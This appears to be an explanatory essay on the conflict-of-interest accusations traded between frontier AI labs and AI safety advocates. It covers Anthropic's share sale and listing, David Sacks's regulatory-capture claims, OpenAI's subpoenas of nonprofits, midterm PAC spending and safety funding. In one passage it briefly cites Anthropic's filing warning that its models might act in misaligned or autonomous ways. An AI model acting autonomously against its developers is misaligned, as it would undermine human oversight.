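# Conflict-of-interest charges between AI builders and AI safety advocates

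## What is a conflict of interest, and what does each side accuse the other of?

In arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), builders and safety advocates accuse each other of having a conflict of interest. Builders are the founders, staff and investors of frontier labs, the companies that make the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety advocates are people and groups whose work is to study, publicise or reduce severe risks from AI, through research, testing or lobbying. The first charge, made by advocates, is that builders understate the danger because they profit from AI. Builders and their allies make the counter-charge that advocates also have stakes, and that these distort what advocates say about the danger.

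Both accusations rely on the concept of a conflict of interest, which people in medicine and public administration have refined over decades but people in the AI dispute tend to use loosely.

### The standard account

The usual definition comes from Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, who applied it to medicine in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). Professional judgement should serve a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of a study, but professionals also have secondary interests, most obviously money. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes Thompson's definition of a conflict as a set of conditions in which judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest".

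In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on this in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, describing a conflict as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence. By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has swayed anyone. In the AI dispute, the primary interest is accuracy about how dangerous a system is, and the secondary interest is whatever the speaker gains by giving one answer over another.

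People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that they would never let money affect their decisions. The committee thought this reply misses the point, because the accusation is about their situation, not their character. It also avoided judging motives because outsiders can seldom discover them and would have to pry into private lives to try seriously. Others reply, "Judge my work, not my finances." The committee answered that most of the people affected by a professional's work can't judge it, and those who can may not be able to until after the damage. This difficulty is extreme for anyone weighing claims about a future AI catastrophe.

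A conflict of interest is a reason to want safeguards or an independent check. It does not show that someone is biased, dishonest or wrong. Either side may be right about whether a model is safe, even if the lab has billions at stake and the advocate's salary depends on the danger. When a secondary interest has distorted a judgement, the committee would use another term, such as scientific misconduct.

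Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judged by how likely undue influence is and how bad the result would be. The likelihood grows with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. The harm depends on the value of the primary interest, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it.

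### Kinds of conflict

An engineer who holds stock options in a lab has a financial interest in the lab's models passing their safety tests. A researcher who made her name by predicting disaster has a non-financial interest, because her reputation suffers if the danger turns out to be small. Conflicts can also be personal or institutional. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much AI safety work and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives an example of a personal conflict in the public summary of its policy: a staff member's spouse is an executive at an organisation that receives its grants. It also acknowledges there that many of its staff have close personal ties to the communities it funds. An institutional conflict arises when a lab that makes its money by selling models also decides when a model is safe enough to sell.

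People disagree about whether non-financial interests can create conflicts of interest, and the counter-charge largely depends on the answer. The 2009 committee counted professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests. It concentrated on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, not because it thought money more corrupting. The US Office of Research Integrity goes further and finds non-financial conflicts throughout academic research.

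Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, object to this widening. They begin with a 2005 Scottish case in which a lifelong smoker sued Imperial Tobacco and lost. The judge thought the company's well-paid expert witnesses were *less* biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had spent their careers researching the subject. Bero and Grundy think this is confused. Everyone has beliefs, training and ambitions, and if these all count as conflicts, then conflicts are everywhere and nobody can do anything about them. They offer some rules of thumb instead. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict of interest, for example by selling shares, but cannot get rid of a discipline or a set of convictions. A conflict also biases people in a consistent direction, whereas a scientist who wants fame can find it on either side of a question. And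 a sponsor's money can bias a whole body of research, which one person's convictions rarely do.

Part of the counter-charge passes these tests. A conviction that AI is dangerous fails the first, since nobody can divest from a belief. A salaried post at an organisation that exists to reduce AI risk is different, because its holder could resign and the post gives her a reason to think the risk is large. The later review *Understanding “interests”* also gives some reason to question Bero and Grundy's position. It reports that researchers have studied non-financial conflicts less than financial ones, but that growing evidence shows non-financial conflicts can cause problems too.

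### The first charge

The first charge is stronger when it doesn't assume that people at the labs lie for money. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with AI safety researchers, describes how a company can pursue profit even when its own staff would naively prefer otherwise. Executives owe a duty to shareholders, and the company may settle on a hiring policy that selects people whose beliefs already suit it. Nobody has to design any of this, because competition favours companies whose habits protect profits. A commenter on the essay adds that lab employees often believe their company's survival *lowers* the risk, since a leading lab can argue for good policies and show that precautions are cheap. The commenter was unsure how mistaken this reasoning is, but it means that an employee can want the company to prosper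 for the sake of safety, and then the commercial interest no longer feels like a temptation. The company's judgement could therefore lean towards release even if everyone there spoke sincerely.

In February 2026 Anthropic offered to let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The offer followed a funding round that valued the company at $380 billion, but the staff sale used a valuation of about $350 billion, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) identified as the company's value before the new investment. Outside investors bought the shares, and sellers needed at least a year's service, Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn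 Valuation*. Anthropic completed the sale in April at about $4.66 billion, or $25.91 a share, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November at $83 a share and that the stock opened at $111.50. An employee who sold 10,000 shares in April received about $259,000, while a colleague who kept the same number held $830,000 in stock at the listing price. The share price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, and the company earns money by releasing models. A finding that the next model is too dangerous to release would delay that income, and many of the people best placed to make that finding are shareholders.

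This conflict is severe by the committee's criteria. According to IBTimes UK's account of the filing, the outstanding staff options alone were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June, which is the estimated value of the shares minus what holders must pay for them. The relationship is long because Anthropic limits how fast many insiders may sell after the listing. A lab has wide discretion when it tests its own models, and if the advocates are right about the danger, the consequences affect everyone.

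Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the worry on the day of the listing, writing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may well mean it, but the 2009 committee thought this kind of reply irrelevant. The company's structure bears on the question more directly. A trust of five financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. How much power this gives the trust is disputable, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

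Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who takes the prospect of human extinction from AI seriously, also makes the first charge against Anthropic over the filing, accusing it of playing down the danger "quite a lot" and treating the problem of controlling AI systems as fairly ordinary. The filing does have about 94 pages of risk factors, in which Anthropic told investors that its models might act in "misaligned, or autonomous ways" and that it could not insure against a catastrophic incident. But investors may sue a company that sells shares without disclosing a hazard, so the length of the list is weak evidence of candour. It also doesn't answer Mowshowitz's complaint, which is about emphasis.

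### The counter-charge

The usual reply to advocates is that they, too, are acting out of self-interest. This accusation combines three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

One charge is that the donors behind AI safety work own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and AI safety groups are likely to be among those that benefit from the company's wealth, according to Transformer. An accuser would need records of who owns the shares and where the grants go to prove this charge. Those records still wouldn't show which way any bias runs, because a donor with a stake in a lab has no obvious reason to fund alarm about that lab's products and might have a reason to fund silence.

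Another accusation is that careers in AI safety depend on people believing that the danger from AI is large. The relevant evidence is about jobs rather than shareholdings. It includes how pay in AI safety compares with the alternatives, whom organisations hire, and what happens to researchers who come to think the risk is small.

The remaining claim, which concerns organisations more than individuals, is that alarm raises money. If a group issues frightening appeals and its budget grows, the appeals may not be the cause, since donors may have been responding to the same events that frightened the group. To support the claim, an accuser would have to compare how much different appeals raise, or how much groups with different messages receive.

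Accusers who have evidence for one of these claims sometimes act as if they had evidence for all of them. Proving all of them would establish a conflict of interest in the sense above, a risk of undue influence, but it would not settle how dangerous AI is.

### Who the parties are, and where they overlap

Four kinds of actor recur in the dispute. Labs build and sell the models. Evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measure what the models can do and assess the risks their developers run. Grantmakers pay for much of the research and advocacy. One is Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Advocacy groups such as PauseAI US campaign for restrictions. Labs have sales to protect, evaluators their access to models, grantmakers the reputation of their past funding decisions, and advocacy groups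 their supporters.

The two camps overlap. Anthropic (2026) described itself as "an AI safety and research company" in the notice of its share filing, and its chief executive, Amodei, is among the most prominent people warning about AI. In January 2026 he published a long essay on the risks, which named AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts. Quartz took the essay's thesis to be that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down, and remarked that venture capital had given Amodei his platform. In September, two months before the company's listing, he urged the whole industry to slow down.

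These warnings count against a simple version of the first charge, that builders always play the danger down, but they count less against a more careful version. A warning about AI in general hurts a builder less than a finding against its own next product, and Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and the listing while its chief executive was issuing the warnings. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. It has committed to admitting outside evaluators, but the rest of Amodei's proposal depends on what its competitors do.

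People also move between the two sides, or belong to both. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of the company's safety policy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer reports that Anthropic recommends in the policy that labs have independent bodies review their safety claims. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do those reviews. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one San Francisco conference of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has financed much AI safety work. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined.

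Many safety researchers work inside the labs, so the same person can face both charges. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, works on reverse-engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, which is safety research by most accounts. He also holds 242.9 million Anthropic shares, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. An advocate could point to the shares if he judged the danger to be modest, and a builder could point to his career, which matters more the greater the danger, if he judged it to be grave. The financial interest is the larger of the two. His pledge to give most of the money away doesn't remove it, because the pledge is voluntary and revocable, a fifth of the stake would still be worth about $4 billion, and wanting more money for his charities also gives him a reason to want the share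 price to rise.

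## Who accuses safety advocates, and what do the accusers have at stake?

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published the best-known early version of the counter-charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He took the counter-charge's main idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) while working at the US Federal Trade Commission.

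### Baptists and bootleggers

Yandle's example was the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays in parts of the American South. Baptists supported these laws because they thought selling alcohol on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. The two groups didn't have to coordinate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politicians who did.

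In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity. The bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would make more money if the government licensed a handful of firms and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. He also argued that people who receive salaries or grants for spreading alarm about AI are probably bootleggers too, however sincere they sound.

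Yandle's model fits the first accusation much better than the second. A bootlegger profits from the rule because it hampers his competitors. A researcher at a nonprofit usually has no competitors whom a licensing law would put out of business. She may instead profit from alarm about AI, which could keep her employed whether or not a law passes. An evaluator is more like a bootlegger if the law would require labs to hire one.

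The model also doesn't settle whether a rule is good. Bootleggers made money from Sunday closing laws whether or not Sunday drinking did any harm. People who oppose a rule can form the same kind of coalition, in which those who distrust the state on principle provide a public justification for investors who would lose money if the state stepped in. Andreessen could fit either role. His firm had billions of dollars in AI start-ups, including the coding company Cursor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

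### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico gave the counter-charge a more concrete basis. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some fellows worked for the legislators and committees considering AI rules.

The critics Bordelon cited feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also feared that the fellows would favour licensing, which could entrench the leading labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon replied that it did not direct its fellows' work.

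A salary from an outside funder with strong views is a conflict of interest by the 2009 committee's definition. Bordelon documented the payments but did not show that a fellow had changed a bill. Two months later he reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate through a different nonprofit, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. If outside funding compromises the Horizon fellows, it is a concern for these fellows too.

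Several of the critics in the first article were academics who study present harms and had no AI company to protect. They competed with existential-risk researchers for attention and grants, but that is a much weaker interest than an investor's. Others who made similar arguments at the time had more money at stake, including Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund.

### "Regulatory capture" and "propaganda money"

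David Sacks, another venture capitalist, made the counter-charge while working in the White House. He was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency until May 2026 and still co-chaired the president's science council that September, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, collects his statements about Anthropic. In May 2025, on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, he said that worries about mass job losses and a superintelligence beyond human control were legitimate. But he thought people were hyping them far beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda.

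In October 2025, David Sacks responded on X to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, by saying that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A safety test or a compliance department costs a large lab little compared with its revenue, but it may cost a start-up more than it can afford. A large lab could therefore frighten the public into demanding rules and end up with fewer competitors.

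Sacks made the argument more specific in August 2026, when he attacked a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He attributed the plan to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and said the body would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted that it would slow American companies so much that China would win.

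Clark said he found the October attack perplexing, because Anthropic agreed with the administration on much of AI policy. MEXC's Indonesian-language article *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks* summarises a longer reply that Amodei published. Sacks had blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei answered that the company had long preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense.

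This is a good answer for start-ups that *buy* Anthropic's models, but Sacks could reply that capture would hurt those that want to build competing ones. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, is better evidence for Amodei. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, an odd provision to support for a company that hopes to crush small rivals. A requirement to get approval before release could hurt those rivals, depending on which models it covered. Sacks's argument is therefore stronger against the 2026 plan than against the law he complained about in 2025.

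LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, calling it one of the good guys. He disclosed that he is a partner at a venture firm that has invested in the company.

In November 2025 Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a whole movement. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of AI existential-risk organisations. She traces much of their money to a few donors in or near effective altruism: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the FTX exchange. By her count they have given more than $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy has given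 by far the most. She concludes that the movement is "a top down one" and that its apparent size is misleading.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that this "propaganda money" had worked: 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, so a gap between them at one date is weak evidence that the donations had an effect. Comparing American opinion before and after the money arrived would be more informative, as would checking whether ordinary Americans fear the same things as the donors.

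Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective altruism, suggested to Roytburg that the billionaires who talk about extinction don't cause most of the public's distrust of AI, because most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs instead. Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure includes money for technical research and other work to study and reduce the risk, as well as for persuading people that it exists. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and saw enormous potential in AI.

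Sacks returned to the theme in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. He told CBS News that politicians had an incentive to amplify fear in an election season. He also suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) in the conservative Washington Examiner. This suggestion is hard to disprove, because almost any well-publicised warning can look orchestrated to someone who expects it to be.

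Other accusers that month focused more on power than profit. The Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaign group that mostly writes about internet censorship, argued in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that people who used to police "disinformation" were moving into AI safety. It said a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts was using its allies in government, industry and the media to win control over a new technology. It singled out METR, as did the commentator Kevin Bass in a widely shared post. On this view, the advocates' secondary interest is influence, which an expert could want without owning shares.

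### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI used a lawsuit by Elon Musk to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had publicly opposed its plan to restructure. Musk claimed in the suit that the company had abandoned its charitable mission. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained that the groups' opposition had raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating.

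In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reported both Kwon's and Sacks's remarks and found that safety groups regarded them as attempts to intimidate critics. One of OpenAI's subpoenas went to Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI asked it for messages about both SB 53 and Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, denied that Musk was behind the group and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

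Another recipient was Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to be more accountable. He described his experience in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*. The institute is itself an advocacy group, and Musk was one of its early donors.

Kwon's question was reasonable, because Musk owns a competing AI company and the public would have had good reason to know if he had been paying OpenAI's critics. Safety advocates often ask the same sort of question about builders. But a subpoena takes up a small nonprofit's time and adds legal fees whatever the answer is, and the state law had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI also had a large financial interest in completing its restructuring, which the nonprofits were trying to stop or change. Achiam's remark deserves more weight than most in this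 dispute because he was criticizing his own employer.

### What Sacks owned

*Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation of David Sacks, is the fullest account of an accuser's own interests. The newspaper has been in litigation with OpenAI over copyright since 2023. Its reporters counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. His filings classed 438 of his investments as software or hardware companies, although the firms promoted themselves as AI businesses. The reporters also said that he had opened the White House to friends from the industry and pushed to remove obstacles for AI companies. The chipmaker Nvidia stood to gain as much as $200 billion in new sales.

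Fortune (2025) noted that Sacks denied the reporters' conclusion that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit". His spokeswoman said that the job had cost him money. He had also received two ethics waivers, in which he agreed to sell most of his crypto and AI assets, according to TechCrunch's article *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. Such a waiver allows an official to work on matters that affect his own investments, once the government has judged his remaining holdings too small to distort his work.

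The waivers show that officials looked at the conflict and that Sacks promised to reduce it, but the newspaper still counted 449 AI-related stakes. It matters how companies are classified, because if a firm that sells AI software counts as a "software company", its owner can sell most of his "AI assets" and keep the firm.

Sacks's position meets the tests that Bero and Grundy proposed for a real conflict of interest. He could have sold everything, and his stakes gave him a steady reason to prefer light regulation. He also had wide discretion, because he was advising a president on policy for the whole industry. An economist with no shares could make the same argument about regulatory capture, so the conflict doesn't refute it. But Sacks's confidence that the fears are overblown should count for less than the same confidence from someone with nothing invested.

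### Money in the midterms

Both camps spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must disclose their donors.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants one light set of federal rules. Its largest backers are a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the Brockmans had given $25 million and sources tied to a16z, which also holds a large stake in OpenAI, had given a further $100 million. It also says that OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the group, though OpenAI insists the group is independent. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded the opposing network, Public First, which wants stricter oversight. Its supporters include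 Anthropic, several Anthropic employees, and Amodei, who gave $1 million himself, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which cites The Intercept.

The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

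| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future made him its first target. He lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan by about four points, although the pro-safety network spent nearly twice as much on his race as Leading the Future did. He also faced a candidate backed by the state's governor and by a separate $10 million from a super PAC that Michael Bloomberg supported, so the result is weak evidence of which side's AI money worked better. Win rates are weak evidence too, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats.

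CNBC's tally of election filings up to 20 October also put the pro-safety groups ahead, at about $39 million to Leading the Future's $34 million, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. But not all of the industry's political money went through Leading the Future. Meta announced $65 million for state-level contests. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. About half of the Brockmans' money must have gone somewhere other than Leading the Future, because Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to the group after OpenAI employees protested about the Bores race.

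These donations create a problem for the bootlegger theory. If strict rules mainly protect the established labs, OpenAI's president and one of its large investors ought to want them, yet they financed the opposition. Strict rules might favour Anthropic in particular, since it has built its reputation on safety and may already do much of what a law would require. That commercial motive is plausible, and HR NEWS describes the contest as one part of the AI industry fighting another. But this claim is narrower than Andreessen's, and it can't explain why donors with no stake in Anthropic gave to the same cause.

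### Who hides their donors?

Public First's network includes Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Americans often call such groups "dark money" organisations. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit, saying that it didn't "want to sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. The nonprofit later had raised $80 million in total, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

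Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its first gift to influence federal elections, and neither party disclosed this until a reporter asked, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Newspapers had assumed that the gift would pay for campaign advertisements. The Intercept described the same restriction in October, after Anthropic had given more.

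The restriction matters less than it seems. A nonprofit of this type may campaign for candidates only if campaigning is not its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. Each dollar Anthropic gives for public education therefore lets the nonprofit spend another donor's dollar on elections. Anthropic did not pay for the advertisements, but its gift raised the limit on what the nonprofit could spend on them. The gift also helped Public First look like a serious rival to Leading the Future, which may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians.

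Some of those other donors are anonymous. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from people it would not name. Anthropic's money could not be used for this, so the $5.5 million must have come from someone else. Six individuals had given to the super PACs openly, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that hiding the other donors seemed "pretty standard".

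Leading the Future was more open on this point because its super PAC named all of its donors. It was not fully open, since it also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. But when Transformer compared them, only Public First Action was passing money from potentially secret donors to super PACs. This is embarrassing for Public First Action, whose leading policy demand is that AI companies be more transparent. The criticism is more credible coming from Transformer, because an outlet funded by Coefficient Giving had little to gain by making a pro-safety group look bad.

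Innovation Council Action, the most secretive of the large groups, is on the other side. Run by the former White House official Taylor Budowich, it claimed in March 2026 that it had $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda, and Sacks publicly welcomed it. It does not disclose its donors either. By June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* could find no record that the group had spent anything on elections, and a video it had posted on YouTube had 15 views. Nobody outside the group has been able to confirm that the $100 million exists or find out whose it is.

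### The backlash of September 2026

After Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X began attacking safety advocates at about the same time. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was responsible. OpenAI had subpoenaed Johnston, and he published the analysis in Model Republic, a publication of his own Midas Project, so he had both a personal and a professional reason to find that the industry was behind the attacks.

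Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of argument, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine had circulated before, but they rose sharply just after the resignation and Amodei's call, a few days later, for the industry to slow down. Johnston said that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." He concluded that much of the posting came from an overlapping network with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. He named a16z, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the *All-In* podcast, among others.

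Johnston also reported evidence that doesn't fit this conclusion. Some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, including the technology commentator Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype. Johnston agreed that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the message about AI risk and that they deserve scepticism.

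Johnston's method can identify who was posting but is much less able to show that they were coordinating. Coxon's thread had 173 million views, and people who disliked it would have responded in the same week without being told to. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so he could not tell whether industry ties were more common among them than among people posting about AI in general. He also did not run the same searches on accounts spreading the warning. One of his nine "lines of attack" was the argument that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, which is an ordinary policy position.

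There is better evidence that someone paid for part of the campaign against safety advocates. Philip Dowdell's November 2026 investigation for Model Republic, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, traced links that more than 80 influencers had posted on X. The links passed through a tracking address that Dowdell connected to Urban Legend, a marketing company whose terms promise creators a fee for each click or sign-up. He found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, and only three of the articles they promoted took a cautious view of it. Most of the posts did not say that they were advertisements, but one that did named Build American AI.

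Dowdell called the payments only likely, because he inferred them from the links and Urban Legend declined to comment. The campaigns also don't show that the industry is united. Many attacked both Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", while others promoted Nvidia's chip sales to China.

Other reporters found Build American AI using similar methods. A marketing agency working for the group offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China, according to the newsletter Obsolete. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked Leading the Future to anonymous accounts that mocked its opponents, including one called "Doomers are dumb". That account had posted generic jokes for months. In October 2025, it and the account of a self-described AI sceptic switched to posting about AI on the same day, and it then began arguing with the sceptic.

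Safety groups also recruit online personalities. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it had reached more people by working with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Advocates have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. ControlAI discussed its work with creators openly, whereas most of the influencers in Dowdell's investigation concealed who was behind their posts. But the video's title is designed to frighten people into clicking, and Sacks accuses the whole movement of roughly the same tactic.

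Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, wrote some of the articles that the influencers promoted. In his newsletter, The Dossier, he has accused Humans First, a conservative group that protests against data centres, of being a front created by effective altruists in San Francisco. In an article there, *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot*, he claims that even a hostile columnist, Virginia Heffernan, did not dispute his facts. By his account, she replied that activists from effective altruism had fostered the group and then handed it to conservatives, and that this was honest coalition-building. If so, Schachtel was right about where Humans First came from, even though he works for an organisation with secret donors and an interest in discrediting the group.

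## How much AI safety money depends on the value of AI companies?

The best-known donors to AI safety made their money at Facebook and Skype, long before frontier labs were worth much. But most of the money that AI safety groups hope to receive over the next few years is in Anthropic shares. AI safety funding therefore depends more on the value of AI companies if one counts promised gifts as well as grants already paid.

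### Grants so far

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $336 million since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. Those figures imply total tracked funding of $840 million to $1.1 billion.

The essay is a shaky source, because it later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's spending on *all* causes since 2011. That can't be right, because Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The figure is more believable for AI safety alone. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a compiled reference page, puts Coefficient's spending on technical AI safety research at about $50 million in 2024, or $63.6 million on a broader count.

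Many groups rely heavily on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a widely signed statement about extinction risk, got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has moved $198 million towards reducing AI risk, but much of it went to organisations that Open Philanthropy also funds. Even the US National Science Foundation's $10.9 million AI safety programme is a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Coefficient turned down a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, whose founder described the field as having "effectively one big funder".

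Jaan Tallinn has a more direct tie to a lab. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* lists him as an observer on its board. He defends the investment on safety grounds. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given $150 million since 2019. He is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores Anthropic and other companies on their safety practices.

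Tallinn's giving began with money from Skype. But any Anthropic shares he kept from 2021 are now worth many times more, and could make up a large part of his wealth. The essay doesn't give the size of his stake, so we can't tell how much of his giving depends on Anthropic.

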